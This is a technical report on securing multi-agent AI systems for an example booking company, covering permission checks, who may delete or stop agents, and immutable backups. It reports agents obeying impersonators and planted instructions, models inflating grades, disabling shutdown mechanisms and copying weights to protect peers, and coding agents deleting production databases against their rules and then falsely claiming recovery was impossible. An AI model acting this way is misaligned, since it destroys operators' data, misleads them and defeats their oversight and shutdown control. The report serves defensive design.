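On API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks, SEAGENT refused no legitimate tasks that used one or two tools and two (5.1%) of those that used three or more. Both refusals happened because a label marked Wikipedia as untrustworthy.

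Checking the rules took less than 6 milliseconds on average. SEAGENT's memory component, which decides what to carry over between a user's requests, added more time, raising the average for one-tool tasks from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds. It also lowered the share of correct tool calls from 73% to 68% overall, which the researchers call modest, but from 74% to 50% on two-tool tasks. In longer tests with several agents, it reduced the amount of text the models processed by about a third.

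The evidence for SEAGENT is weakest on the points that matter most to the booking company. The researchers found no large test set for confused deputies, so they relied on case studies such as the smart lock. Their tests of ordinary work with several agents used no labels or rules, so the results don't show how often SEAGENT would refuse legitimate requests between agents.

At the booking company, SEAGENT might block many tool calls. One of its standard rules blocks calls to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes data if untrusted outside information led to the call. Like the rule in Conflux, this could block repairs that customers had asked for. Having SEAGENT ask an engineer instead would bring back approval fatigue. SEAGENT also allows any action that no rule covers, whereas fail-safe defaults would deny it.

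### Two other permission systems

Before issuing a token for each action, AGENTCAP checks that the agent may take that action for its stated purpose and that sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a trusted source. It accepts a recipient named in the user's own request but rejects one that appears only in a retrieved document.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that gives each agent its own permissions. Before any agent reads the repository, a model given only the user's request and the file names predicts which permissions the whole job will need. Ordinary software then fixes those permissions as an upper limit, and each helper agent gets some of them.

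The CapScope evaluation used a code-repair job in which one agent coordinated, one ran tests and one edited the code. In a typical attack, an attacker plants a notice in the test output that a signing key has changed, with an instruction to replace it in a source file. The attack fails because the agent that reads the test output isn't allowed to change that file, even if the agent that edits code is. A single policy for the whole job would have to allow both agents to change it.

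| System | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Effect on legitimate work | Evidence on delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEAGENT | the path of information | 39% and 0% (AgentDojo) | 0% to 5.1% false refusals | case studies |
| AGENTCAP, with GPT-5.4 | each action and its details | 33% and 0% (AgentDojo) | 7.2 points fewer tasks completed | blocked all 9 attempts to misuse delegated permissions |
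| CapScope | each agent's own permissions | 33–47 of 75 and 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 repairs, against 68–72 without it | every run used helpers |

These figures can't be ranked against each other because the models, attacks and policies differ. Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed criteria for such comparisons. The results also depend heavily on the policies. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote theirs after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, which a real company can't do for future tasks, although they didn't adjust the policies after seeing the results. With the older GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded, some through details the policy didn't protect. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence.

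CapScope's result is the most useful for the booking company because it shows that separate permissions for each agent can stop attacks that a shared policy lets through, though it comes from only five small repair tasks. Bouras and colleagues also warn that an agent allowed to run tests will run whatever code the tests load, so planted code can use that agent's account. The company therefore still needs to isolate the test server from everything important.

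The inventory should include AGENTCAP's trust score, which starts at 0.8 for each agent and falls by 30% after every refused request. After three refusals in a row, the score is 0.27, and AGENTCAP cancels the agent's permissions and isolates it. This contains a hijacked agent quickly. But anyone whose text can provoke the planner into making three refused requests in a row could shut it down without holding any permission over it.

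### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known demonstration of missing boundaries. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to six agents and trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, with Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. They used email and the chat service Discord, could run any command on their own machines, and could edit any file in their workspaces, including their own operating instructions.

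Each agent had its own name, owner and virtual machine, so the company's first steps were largely in place. But the agents had no reliable way to identify who was giving them orders, and no protection for their instructions.

In the simplest failures, agents obeyed people who didn't own them. A researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine other people's emails. Ash was a confused deputy because it used its right to read the mailbox on behalf of someone who had no such right. The mail tool should have checked on whose behalf Ash was reading. The agents' own judgement was a poor substitute for that check. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

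In the identity-spoofing case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed the different account number and refused. When the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the name without checking. On the researcher's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory and character, changed its name and gave the researcher administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's account number into the agent's instructions. That would help, but it would still depend on the model checking the number. It would be safer for the software that receives messages to check the number and refuse administrative requests from anyone else.

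In a third attack, a researcher gained partial control of Ash without impersonating anyone. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The document was on an outside website where the researcher could keep editing it, and the researcher added "holidays" with instructions for how agents should behave on those days. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down, sent unauthorised emails and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

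Nothing controlled who could write the text that Ash treated as its rules, so saving the link gave an outsider the right to modify Ash. The booking company can prevent this by keeping instructions in files that only engineers can write to, and by not letting agents load rules from anywhere else. The agents would then no longer be able to improve their own instructions, which some teams will miss. Ash's power to remove people from the server should also have belonged to a separate role.

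Some attacks failed. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly, even though it shared storage with the mail server and probably could have. Running it on a separate machine would have removed that option. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the email were true, and then took each other's agreement as further proof. If the booking company lets one agent approve another's work, the approver should rely on different evidence.

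Shapira and colleagues say their study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. They didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, and several people had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice that its agents aren't meant for several users and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to their chat channels. Following that advice would have kept the strangers out, but the booking company can't follow it for the planner, whose job is to read messages from strangers.

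## Deciding who may delete an agent

When the booking company separated its agents' roles, it temporarily transferred the right to delete agents from the deployer to an engineer. A lasting arrangement must specify who may delete each agent, under what conditions, and what happens when that party is mistaken, deceived or unavailable.

The Graham–Denning model (1972), one of the early formal models of computer security, required permission to create or delete a subject. It has subjects, objects and eight rules. Four rules cover creating and deleting subjects and objects, and the other four cover reading, granting, transferring and deleting access rights. Each object has an owner, and each subject has a controller, another subject with special rights over it. A rule applies only if its precondition holds in the access matrix *A*. For example, *x* may delete object *o* only if the cell *A*[*x*,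 *o*] contains the right "owner", which goes to whoever created *o*. Likewise, sharing a system with an agent isn't enough to delete it without a right over that agent.

The model leaves other decisions to the designer. It determines whether *x* holds the right, but not whether *x* has a good reason to use it, and it has no step for pausing an agent or saving a copy first. Deleting a subject also removes its row and column from the matrix, so an investigator can't later see what the agent was allowed to do unless someone recorded it. If the deleted agent controlled others, they need a new controller. If the company deletes the coder while its repair helper is running, there might be nobody left with the right to end the helper.

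### Who could hold the right

| Holder | If it makes a mistake | If someone manipulates it | If it is unavailable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent itself | It destroys its own memory or good work | A false accusation or forged order may be enough | A frozen agent never ends |
| Its parent | It ends a helper too early | A hijacked parent can remove all its helpers | Helpers carry on unsupervised |
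| Any peer | One bad decision can remove any agent | An attacker needs to fool only the most gullible agent | Another peer can act |
| A supervising agent | It can remove every agent it supervises | One successful attack endangers the whole group | Nothing can delete an agent until someone repairs it |
| A vote of agents | The voters may share the mistake | An attacker needs enough votes, or enough absent voters | The vote stalls, or a few agents decide |
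| A human | The wrong agent disappears | A false report or an impersonator can mislead the person | Deletion waits until morning |
| A human and a program | The program catches errors it can look up, but not bad judgement | An attacker must deceive the person and satisfy the program | Deletion waits for both |

Letting every agent delete its peers is the easiest option to rule out. Suppose ten agents share a system, and each has a 1% chance in any week of wrongly deciding to delete another. If these mistakes are independent, at least one happens in about 10% of weeks (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

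Even if an agent can delete only itself, an attacker may be able to persuade it to do so. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that receive false reports of their own errors. In one case, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol correctly moved six current data files to a new storage location and checked the result. It had inherited notes containing a false claim that it had previously approved wrong file references, and an instruction to point the references at an older folder if its work was unconfirmed. The agent found that the older copies were out of date but redirected the references to them anyway. The same model did the same thing in a second agent program.

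An agent that overrides its own correct findings like this might also be persuaded that it has been compromised and should erase itself. Ash, the agent that deleted its memory files at an impostor's request, needed even less persuasion. The booking company therefore lets its agents end their own processes but not erase their stored state.

It makes sense to give a parent agent the right to delete its short-lived helpers. The coder can end the repair helper when the repair is finished, and if it does so too early, it can start another. Giving each helper an expiry time ensures that it still ends if the parent crashes.

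For the four main agents, which have their own memories and accounts, the company requires both an engineer and a program to approve a deletion. The program checks facts that a tired engineer might skip, such as whether a saved copy exists. The engineer decides whether the company still needs the agent, which the program can't determine. Requiring both approvals will sometimes delay a deletion, which is acceptable as long as someone can pause the agent in the meantime.

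### Agents asked to shut down other agents

A supervising agent works overnight and can follow forty agents at once, which makes it the most appealing alternative to a human, but it may not carry out a shutdown faithfully.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. Seven models each played a "critic agent" at a fictional AI company. The critic either graded another model's work or managed the files containing that model's weights, the numbers produced by training that the model needs to run. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown.

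Nobody told the critics to prevent a peer model's shutdown, but all seven models did so at significant rates. They inflated grades, changed a settings file to disable the shutdown mechanism, or copied weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with its peer. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

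One objection is that such tests provoke the behaviour. Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier experiments tried to save themselves largely because the prompts stressed the importance of the goal, and that these attempts almost disappeared without that language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that the new prompts contained no such language. The team also tried the weight-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which companies use for real work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights.

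An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), tested five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The critics learned about the relationship from a record with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer or 2.1 for a bad one. In most scenarios, they again protected good peers more than bad ones, but the rates were less consistent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of their original rates, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also reran Gemini 3 Flash and no longer got its published figures, possibly because Google had changed the model. The direction of the effect therefore looks solid, but the percentages aren't reliable enough to base a design on.

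The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected humans and AIs about equally, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs. Neither team knows what causes the behaviour.

Retiring an agent at the booking company differs from these experiments because it would delete the agent's memory and account but leave the weights with the vendor. The supervising agent might find that easier to accept. But the agents in Anthropic's server experiment readily killed one another's processes. Models have spared agents they should have shut down and attacked agents they should have left alone, so the company needs to plan for both errors. A supervising agent can still report problems, but it shouldn't produce the only score that decides whether an agent survives, and it shouldn't be able to edit the shutdown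 settings.

### Votes and quorums

A *quorum* is the number of separate approvals an action needs. Under a 70% rule like the one in Emergence World, removing one of ten agents takes seven votes. But if the rule counts only the agents present, a group of three must agree unanimously, since two votes would be only 67%, and a single remaining agent can decide alone. An agent that can lock out the others could then delete them within the rules.

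Counting votes against all ten registered agents prevents this, but if four are offline, the remaining six can't reach seven votes even when they all agree. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) lists this kind of deadlock among the ways joint decisions fail, along with false alarms and attackers who corrupt the group's judgement. The paper uses an imagined case in which everyday objects acting as agents try to help a bullied teenager. For deletion, deadlock is usually the least harmful of these failures, because the agent can stay paused until a person decides.

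Requiring several approvals protects against mistakes only if the approvers make different mistakes. Suppose a deletion needs three approvals, and each approver wrongly approves 10% of bad requests. If their errors are independent, all three approve 0.1% of bad requests (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose a shared flaw makes all three approve 8% of bad requests. Each still errs 10% of the time, and the other 2 percentage points come from its own mistakes. Those mistakes rarely coincide, so about 80 out of 1,000 bad requests get through instead of one.

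| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each approver's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| All three wrong together | 0.1% | about 8% |
| All four wrong, after adding a similar approver | 0.01% | about 8% |

Testing each approver separately would give 10% in both columns. To tell the columns apart, the company has to give all the approvers the same bad requests and count how often they all approve the same one.

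Three copies of one model probably belong nearer the second column. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at once and asked them to build a game, 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players can cooperate or betray each other, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

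Choosing a name is a different task from approving a deletion, so these results can't confirm or rule out a shared error rate of 8%. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more because their histories will differ. But an approver adds little protection if it is a copy of the requester with the same instructions and evidence. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families, and notes that using different families is unusual in practice.

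Having different models vote doesn't help much if they all read the same forged error report. Voters can also fail to combine what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. After discussion, groups running Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes. Groups running other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

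For most of those models, one fully informed approver would have been better than a vote. If the company wants several approvals, it should show every approver the whole file and have at least one check the facts at their source. It should also expect more refusals. If each of three approvers wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, and their errors are independent, requiring all three to approve blocks 14% of good requests.

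### A deletion procedure

Suppose the company has installed a new version of the coder and the planner proposes deleting the old one. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The planner submits a request that names the exact running copy and gives a reason. This changes nothing yet.
2. An engineer whom the planner can't modify or impersonate reviews the request. The gate looks up whether the old coder has unfinished tasks or running helpers.
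3. The gate suspends the old coder and freezes its account and credentials. Otherwise, someone with a stolen key could keep acting as the agent.
4. The company waits for seven days, during which any engineer can cancel the deletion.
5. The gate saves the agent's instructions, memory, settings and list of permissions where no agent can change or delete them. It does this after suspension because a running agent could alter its files during the copying.
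6. The gate checks that the copy is readable, deletes the agent and confirms that its process, account and credentials are gone.
7. The gate completes the log entry with the names of the requester and approver, their reasons, the times and the location of the copy.

If the company replaces the engineer in step 2 with an agent, the search for effective authority should show that the requester can't reach the approver and that no third agent can reach both. An agent that could rewrite both the planner's instructions and the approver's settings could have the planner submit a request and the approver approve it.

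The right waiting period depends on how soon someone would notice the agent's absence. Seven days should be enough for a coding agent that works daily. An agent that prepares invoices once a month could be missing for weeks before anybody needed it, so its waiting period should cover at least one billing run.

This procedure is far too slow to deal with a hijacked agent, which is one reason to give more parties the right to suspend an agent than the right to delete one. A fully suspended agent, with its credentials frozen, can't take new actions, so deleting it would add little immediate protection. Wrongly suspending an agent also does much less harm than wrongly deleting it.

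Suppose only one in ten alarms about the deployer is correct. Suspending it for an hour after each alarm is still worthwhile if an hour of hijacked activity would do more harm than nine needless suspensions, which is probably true for an agent that controls the live servers. Deleting it after each alarm would destroy a healthy agent nine times out of ten.

The company therefore lets any engineer suspend any agent, lets a monitoring program do so when it detects certain alarms, and lets parents suspend their helpers. But agents can misuse suspension. Kanchi's release experiment showed that even a reversible interruption may make another agent miss its deadline, so the gate limits how often and for how long a parent can suspend a helper. Suspensions by the monitoring program last until an engineer has looked at the alarm, since ending them automatically could release a hijacked agent when no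 engineer is watching.

### Stopping an agent without its consent

No agent should be able to veto a human's stop command, because the agent that most needs stopping could use the veto to keep running. An agent also has a veto in practice, though a less obvious one, if the command passes through it, if the company waits for it to finish saving its work, or if it can leave behind a script that restarts it.

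An agent that accepts being stopped when it works alone may resist shutdown when another agent is present. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, according to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when a peer was present, compared with 1% when there was none.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically how this can happen even when agents have no wish to preserve themselves. In its example, one marketing manager oversees two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign and override the manager's kill switch, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly.

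An agent working alone prefers to wait if it is sufficiently unsure about the profit. Let *μ* be the profit it expects, *σ* the standard deviation of its estimate, and *β* a measure of how erratic it thinks the manager is. If its beliefs follow a normal distribution, it waits when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*).

In the example, *σ* and *β* are both 1, so the limit is 0.5. Each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign, so either would wait if the other campaign were off. But each expects the other's campaign to lose 0.48. If both run, the company splits the budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's profit plus 60% of the second's. These are the profits each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first:

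| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 expects a profit of 0.39 if it waits and 0.41 if it launches, because if it waits, the manager could run only the other campaign, which agent 1 thinks is bad. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching, expecting 0.10 instead of 0.03. Neither can then expect more by changing course alone, so both bypass the manager, even though each expects less profit than if both had waited.

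The example has narrow margins, since agent 1's first gain is only 0.02 and 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem doesn't arise when the joint profit is the sum of the two separate profits, but report that it does under many other ways of combining them. Their analysis covers two agents that choose at the same time and can't communicate, and it doesn't test how language models behave.

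The table also shows that, without the option to launch, each agent's best choice is to wait, whatever the other does. The agents can bypass the manager only because they can override the switch, so the company should put the switch where no agent can reach it.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) supports the same design for a different reason. For a language model, an instruction to stop is "only another consideration the model weighs", so stopping the system also depends on who controls the permissions of the program that runs the model. Training might make agents more willing to stop, but Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that show how difficult this is. They suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

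An agent that obeys every order to stop is dangerous too, because attackers can give orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), planted instructions led simulated agents to shut down a crew's life support, and the authority of the source mattered far more than how deadly the request was. The test software in *ShutdownMod* (2026) lets an agent verify the digital signature on a stop request before deciding whether to comply. The booking company can instead have its gate verify the signature and stop the agent, whether or not the model complies.

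Suppose the gate can cut off an agent's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The model doesn't have to cooperate, because it can't request more actions without producing output. But a fast program could do damage in that time. At 30 requests a second, the rate in Anthropic's job-queue test, it could send another 1,050. Programs that the agent has already started may keep running after its model stops, so the gate should also end those programs and freeze the agent's accounts.

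Measures that protect an agent from its peers can make it harder for people to stop. The backup keeper has its own machine partly so that the deployer can't interfere with it, but an engineer without access to that machine couldn't stop it either. The company therefore gives at least two engineers the means to stop every agent, using credentials that no agent can read. Stopping an agent can also be a mistake, since halting the backup keeper halfway through a restore could leave the bookings database incomplete. The agent may warn the engineer and have its objection logged, but this doesn't delay the halt. Claude Haiku 4.5's open protests would be acceptable on those terms.

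This authority covers only agents the company runs. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can reach every agent in a system it governs alone, but not every agent in an environment it shares with other organisations. If the planner began exchanging messages with a hotel chain's agent, the company's engineers could stop the planner and close the connection, but only the hotel chain could stop its own agent.

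## Keeping backups that no agent can delete

The deletion procedure saves a copy of the agent before deleting it, but that copy is useful only if whatever destroyed the original can't destroy the copy too. Across the system, no agent that can delete something may also delete its backup or change the backup's schedule, encryption key or retention period (how long the system keeps each copy).

Each of the last three powers lets an agent destroy backups indirectly. If an agent shortens the retention period from 30 days to one, the clean-up program erases the other 29 daily copies that night. If it switches off the schedule, the existing copies expire one by one and nothing replaces them. If it destroys the encryption key, the copies still exist but nobody can read them.

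The requirement also covers what an agent can do through other agents, so the designer checks whether any agent's effective authority lets it destroy both some data and the backups of that data.

The booking company fails this check. Its backup keeper can destroy the live data, because restoring the bookings database means overwriting it, and it also deletes old copies from the backup store. The gate lets the backup keeper delete only expired copies, but that is little protection if the backup keeper sets the expiry dates.

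### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database (one that holds live data) with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent said that rollback, or returning to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

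That was false. Lemkin soon wrote, in a post that LatestLY reprinted, that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune's account (2025) differs slightly, describing the recovery as manual. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already said that a rollback includes database changes.

SaaStr says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and that its false claim nearly prevented the recovery. If Lemkin had believed the claim, the loss could have become permanent. After an incident, people should check the backup system to find out what they can recover, rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

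In a post reprinted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases. SaaStr lists further changes: one-click restore, agent access to the recovery documentation, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental companies. According to his *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command that deleted the production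 database and its backups in nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, and the agent wrote afterwards that it had broken them. Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume, so the newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old.

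Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to the whole account and that the command ran immediately, although the same deletion through Railway's website would have waited 48 hours. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited at all. Abdelwahab says customers could limit one to a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. A token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the loss.

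They also differ on the backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them "look unavailable" and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copies Railway used, but says PocketOS got all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

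*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restore took 30 minutes once they were in contact. But the restore came about two days after the deletion. Until then, PocketOS ran on the three-month-old copy while Crane helped customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

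Railway now delays every volume deletion by 48 hours, including deletions by command, and delays deleting the backups as well. Other customers' cases show how little of this a company can rely on:

- In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer deleted a volume by command eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.
- After the change, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same rescue. A database command had erased the data but left the volume intact, and the answer was that the safeguards in the PocketOS case didn't cover this.
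- In muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss*, the reply distinguishes deleting a volume, which has the 48-hour delay, from wiping it, which apparently doesn't.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups and that only copies exported elsewhere survive the deletion of a project. It includes a script that exports a copy every night and suggests adding a step that removes old copies. The program running the script would then hold a key that can delete every exported copy, so an agent that obtained the key could delete them all too.

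### Locks on stored copies

An *immutable backup* is a saved copy that nobody can change or delete before a set date, so a program can create copies without being able to destroy them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers two kinds of lock on its backup vaults, and its *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes the same two for individual stored files. Akamai, another provider, uses the same design, according to its *Use Object Lock to protect data*.

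| | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can delete a copy early | Users with a special permission | Nobody, including the account's most powerful user |
| Who can shorten the retention period | The same users | Nobody |
| How to correct a mistake | A permitted user changes the lock | For a vault, remove the lock during a grace period of at least three days |
| What still destroys the copies | Misuse of the permission | Closing the AWS account |

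Governance mode protects against ordinary agents but not against one that has obtained an administrator's access. AWS also notes that its web console automatically sends the signal to bypass a governance lock, so an administrator who deletes a locked file there will succeed.

The booking company could reduce that risk by letting nobody hold the bypass permission day to day and requiring two engineers to approve each temporary grant. Staff could still delete backups early for good reasons, but the safeguard would fail if both engineers made the same mistake.

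With compliance mode, the company only has to trust whoever can close the account. When a customer closes an account, AWS keeps the backups for 90 days and then deletes them, even if they are locked. The company should therefore keep its backups in a separate account that no agent can log in to, and let only people close that account. Someone who steals the main account's password then can't destroy the backups.

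Locks have other limits. They protect existing copies but don't ensure that anyone makes new ones, so a program outside the agents' control should raise an alarm when a nightly copy doesn't arrive. They preserve corrupted copies along with good ones. A locked copy may also be temporarily unusable. AWS gives the example of a setting that disables machine images and blocks restores from them until someone reverses it.

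A locked file can also look deleted. After an ordinary delete request, the storage service reports success and adds a marker that hides the file, but it keeps the protected version. An agent could then honestly report that it had deleted the backups, and an engineer who saw an empty folder might believe it.

### What locks cost

Storage is cheap for a small company. At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month, fourteen full copies of a 20-gigabyte database cost $4.20 a month, and fourteen copies of a two-terabyte database cost about $420. Systems that save only the changes between copies need less storage.

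Mistakes can be more expensive when backups can't be deleted. In *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, an AWS customer had accidentally set a backup to last forever, and other users replied that nobody could remove it. AWS lets customers set a maximum retention period, and any backup job with a longer one fails. That limit is worth setting before the lock takes effect. Permission to extend a retention period should also be granted carefully, because an agent that has it could lock worthless data for decades at the company's expense.

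Privacy law is the harder problem, because European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. If a customer of the booking company uses that right, an engineer can remove the record from the live database, but the locked copies keep it until they expire. The company can use short lock periods and keep a separate list of erased customers, so that it can delete their records again after every restore.

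Another method is to encrypt each customer's data with its own key and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. This makes the locked copies unreadable, but it also means that anyone who can destroy keys can effectively delete backups, so no agent should have that permission. Whether either method satisfies the law depends on the country and the data. The company should settle that with a lawyer before choosing compliance mode, since it can't reverse that choice later.

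### How long to keep copies

Suppose the system copies the planner's memory at the end of every day. On day 3, something corrupts the memory, perhaps a false refund policy planted in a customer's message. An engineer notices on day 12.

| Retention | Copies left on day 12 | Newest clean copy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | days 5 to 11 | none | The planner has to start again or run on repaired memory |
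| 14 days | day 2 and earlier, and days 3 to 11 | day 2 | About nine days of work to replay or lose |

More generally, if the corruption happens on day *c* and someone notices on day *n*, the newest clean copy is from day *c* − 1. That copy survives only if backups are kept for at least *n* − *c* + 1 days, which is 10 days in this example. With 14 days of copies, the company could have noticed as late as day 16 and still had a clean copy. The retention period should therefore depend on how long problems go unnoticed, which can be a long time for an altered memory.

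Keeping a few older copies is a cheap way to extend this. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. In the example, by day 12 every remaining daily copy would be corrupted, but the last weekly copy from before day 3 would be clean. It could be up to a week older than the day-2 copy, so the company might lose up to 16 days of work instead of nine.

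On day 12, the engineer first stops the clean copies from expiring during the investigation. AWS offers a *legal hold*, which protects a stored file until someone with permission removes the hold. The engineer then looks for the newest clean copy. If the corruption stayed in the memory once it got in, the engineer can repeatedly check the middle copy and rule out half of those remaining, so fourteen copies need at most four checks.

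*ChronoMem* (2026), a version-control system for agent memory, always restores the whole memory, so it would also remove the true entries made after day 2. The company could instead load the clean copy next to the corrupted one and have a person copy over the later entries worth keeping. This takes time, and the person may copy a false entry by mistake.

### What to save for each agent

A copy of an agent's memory isn't enough to restore the agent.

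| Item | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions | The agent returns with the wrong job or outdated rules |
| Memory | It repeats old work and forgets what people told it |
| Settings | It may run commands without asking, or stop where it used to continue |
| Tool versions | A tool may expect different inputs or do something different |
| Model version | The same instructions may produce different behaviour |
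| Permissions | Nobody can tell what the agent was allowed to do |
| Pending tasks | Work disappears, or two agents do it |

The company doesn't control the model version, and the vendor may have retired the model by the time anyone needs it. The company can save the model's name and settings, then test the restored agent on whichever model is available.

The saved permissions are a record for investigators and shouldn't automatically take effect when the agent is restored. An engineer may have removed one of them since the backup was made, possibly because of the incident that led to the restore. The agent should get its current permissions and new credentials.

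### Restoring one agent among several

If the company restores only the coder from Monday's copy, the coder's memory will list the double-booking repair as not started, even though the planner has marked it finished and the repaired program is already on the live servers. The coder may then write a second repair that conflicts with the first. PocketOS had the same problem between its database and its payment provider. After PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy, the provider was still billing new customers whose accounts no longer existed.

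Even if the system saves every agent each night, the copies may not match if they were made at different times. Suppose the system copies the planner at 1:00 and the coder at 3:00, and the planner assigns task 57 to the coder at 2:00. After a restore, the coder is working on a task that the planner has no record of. A *coordinated checkpoint* avoids this mismatch. The system pauses all the agents, waits for messages and tool calls in progress to finish, copies everything and then lets the agents continue. The drawback is that every agent has to wait for the slowest tool call.

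*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a single agent. Its system freezes the agent's files and running programs, copies both, and records how many calls the agent has made to outside services. On nine system-administration tasks, copying after every tool call added 1% to the completion time, compared with 20% for full copies. On 16 software-building tasks, the figures were under 3% and 59%. The tests replayed recorded actions, so they show that frequent copies add little time, but not how well agents recover from real mistakes.

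They tested an agent's own use of rollback only in games. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier states scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't, and in two other games it scored 1.4 times as much. An agent that couldn't return to earlier states but still had its states copied also beat the ordinary agent, so rollback doesn't explain the whole gain.

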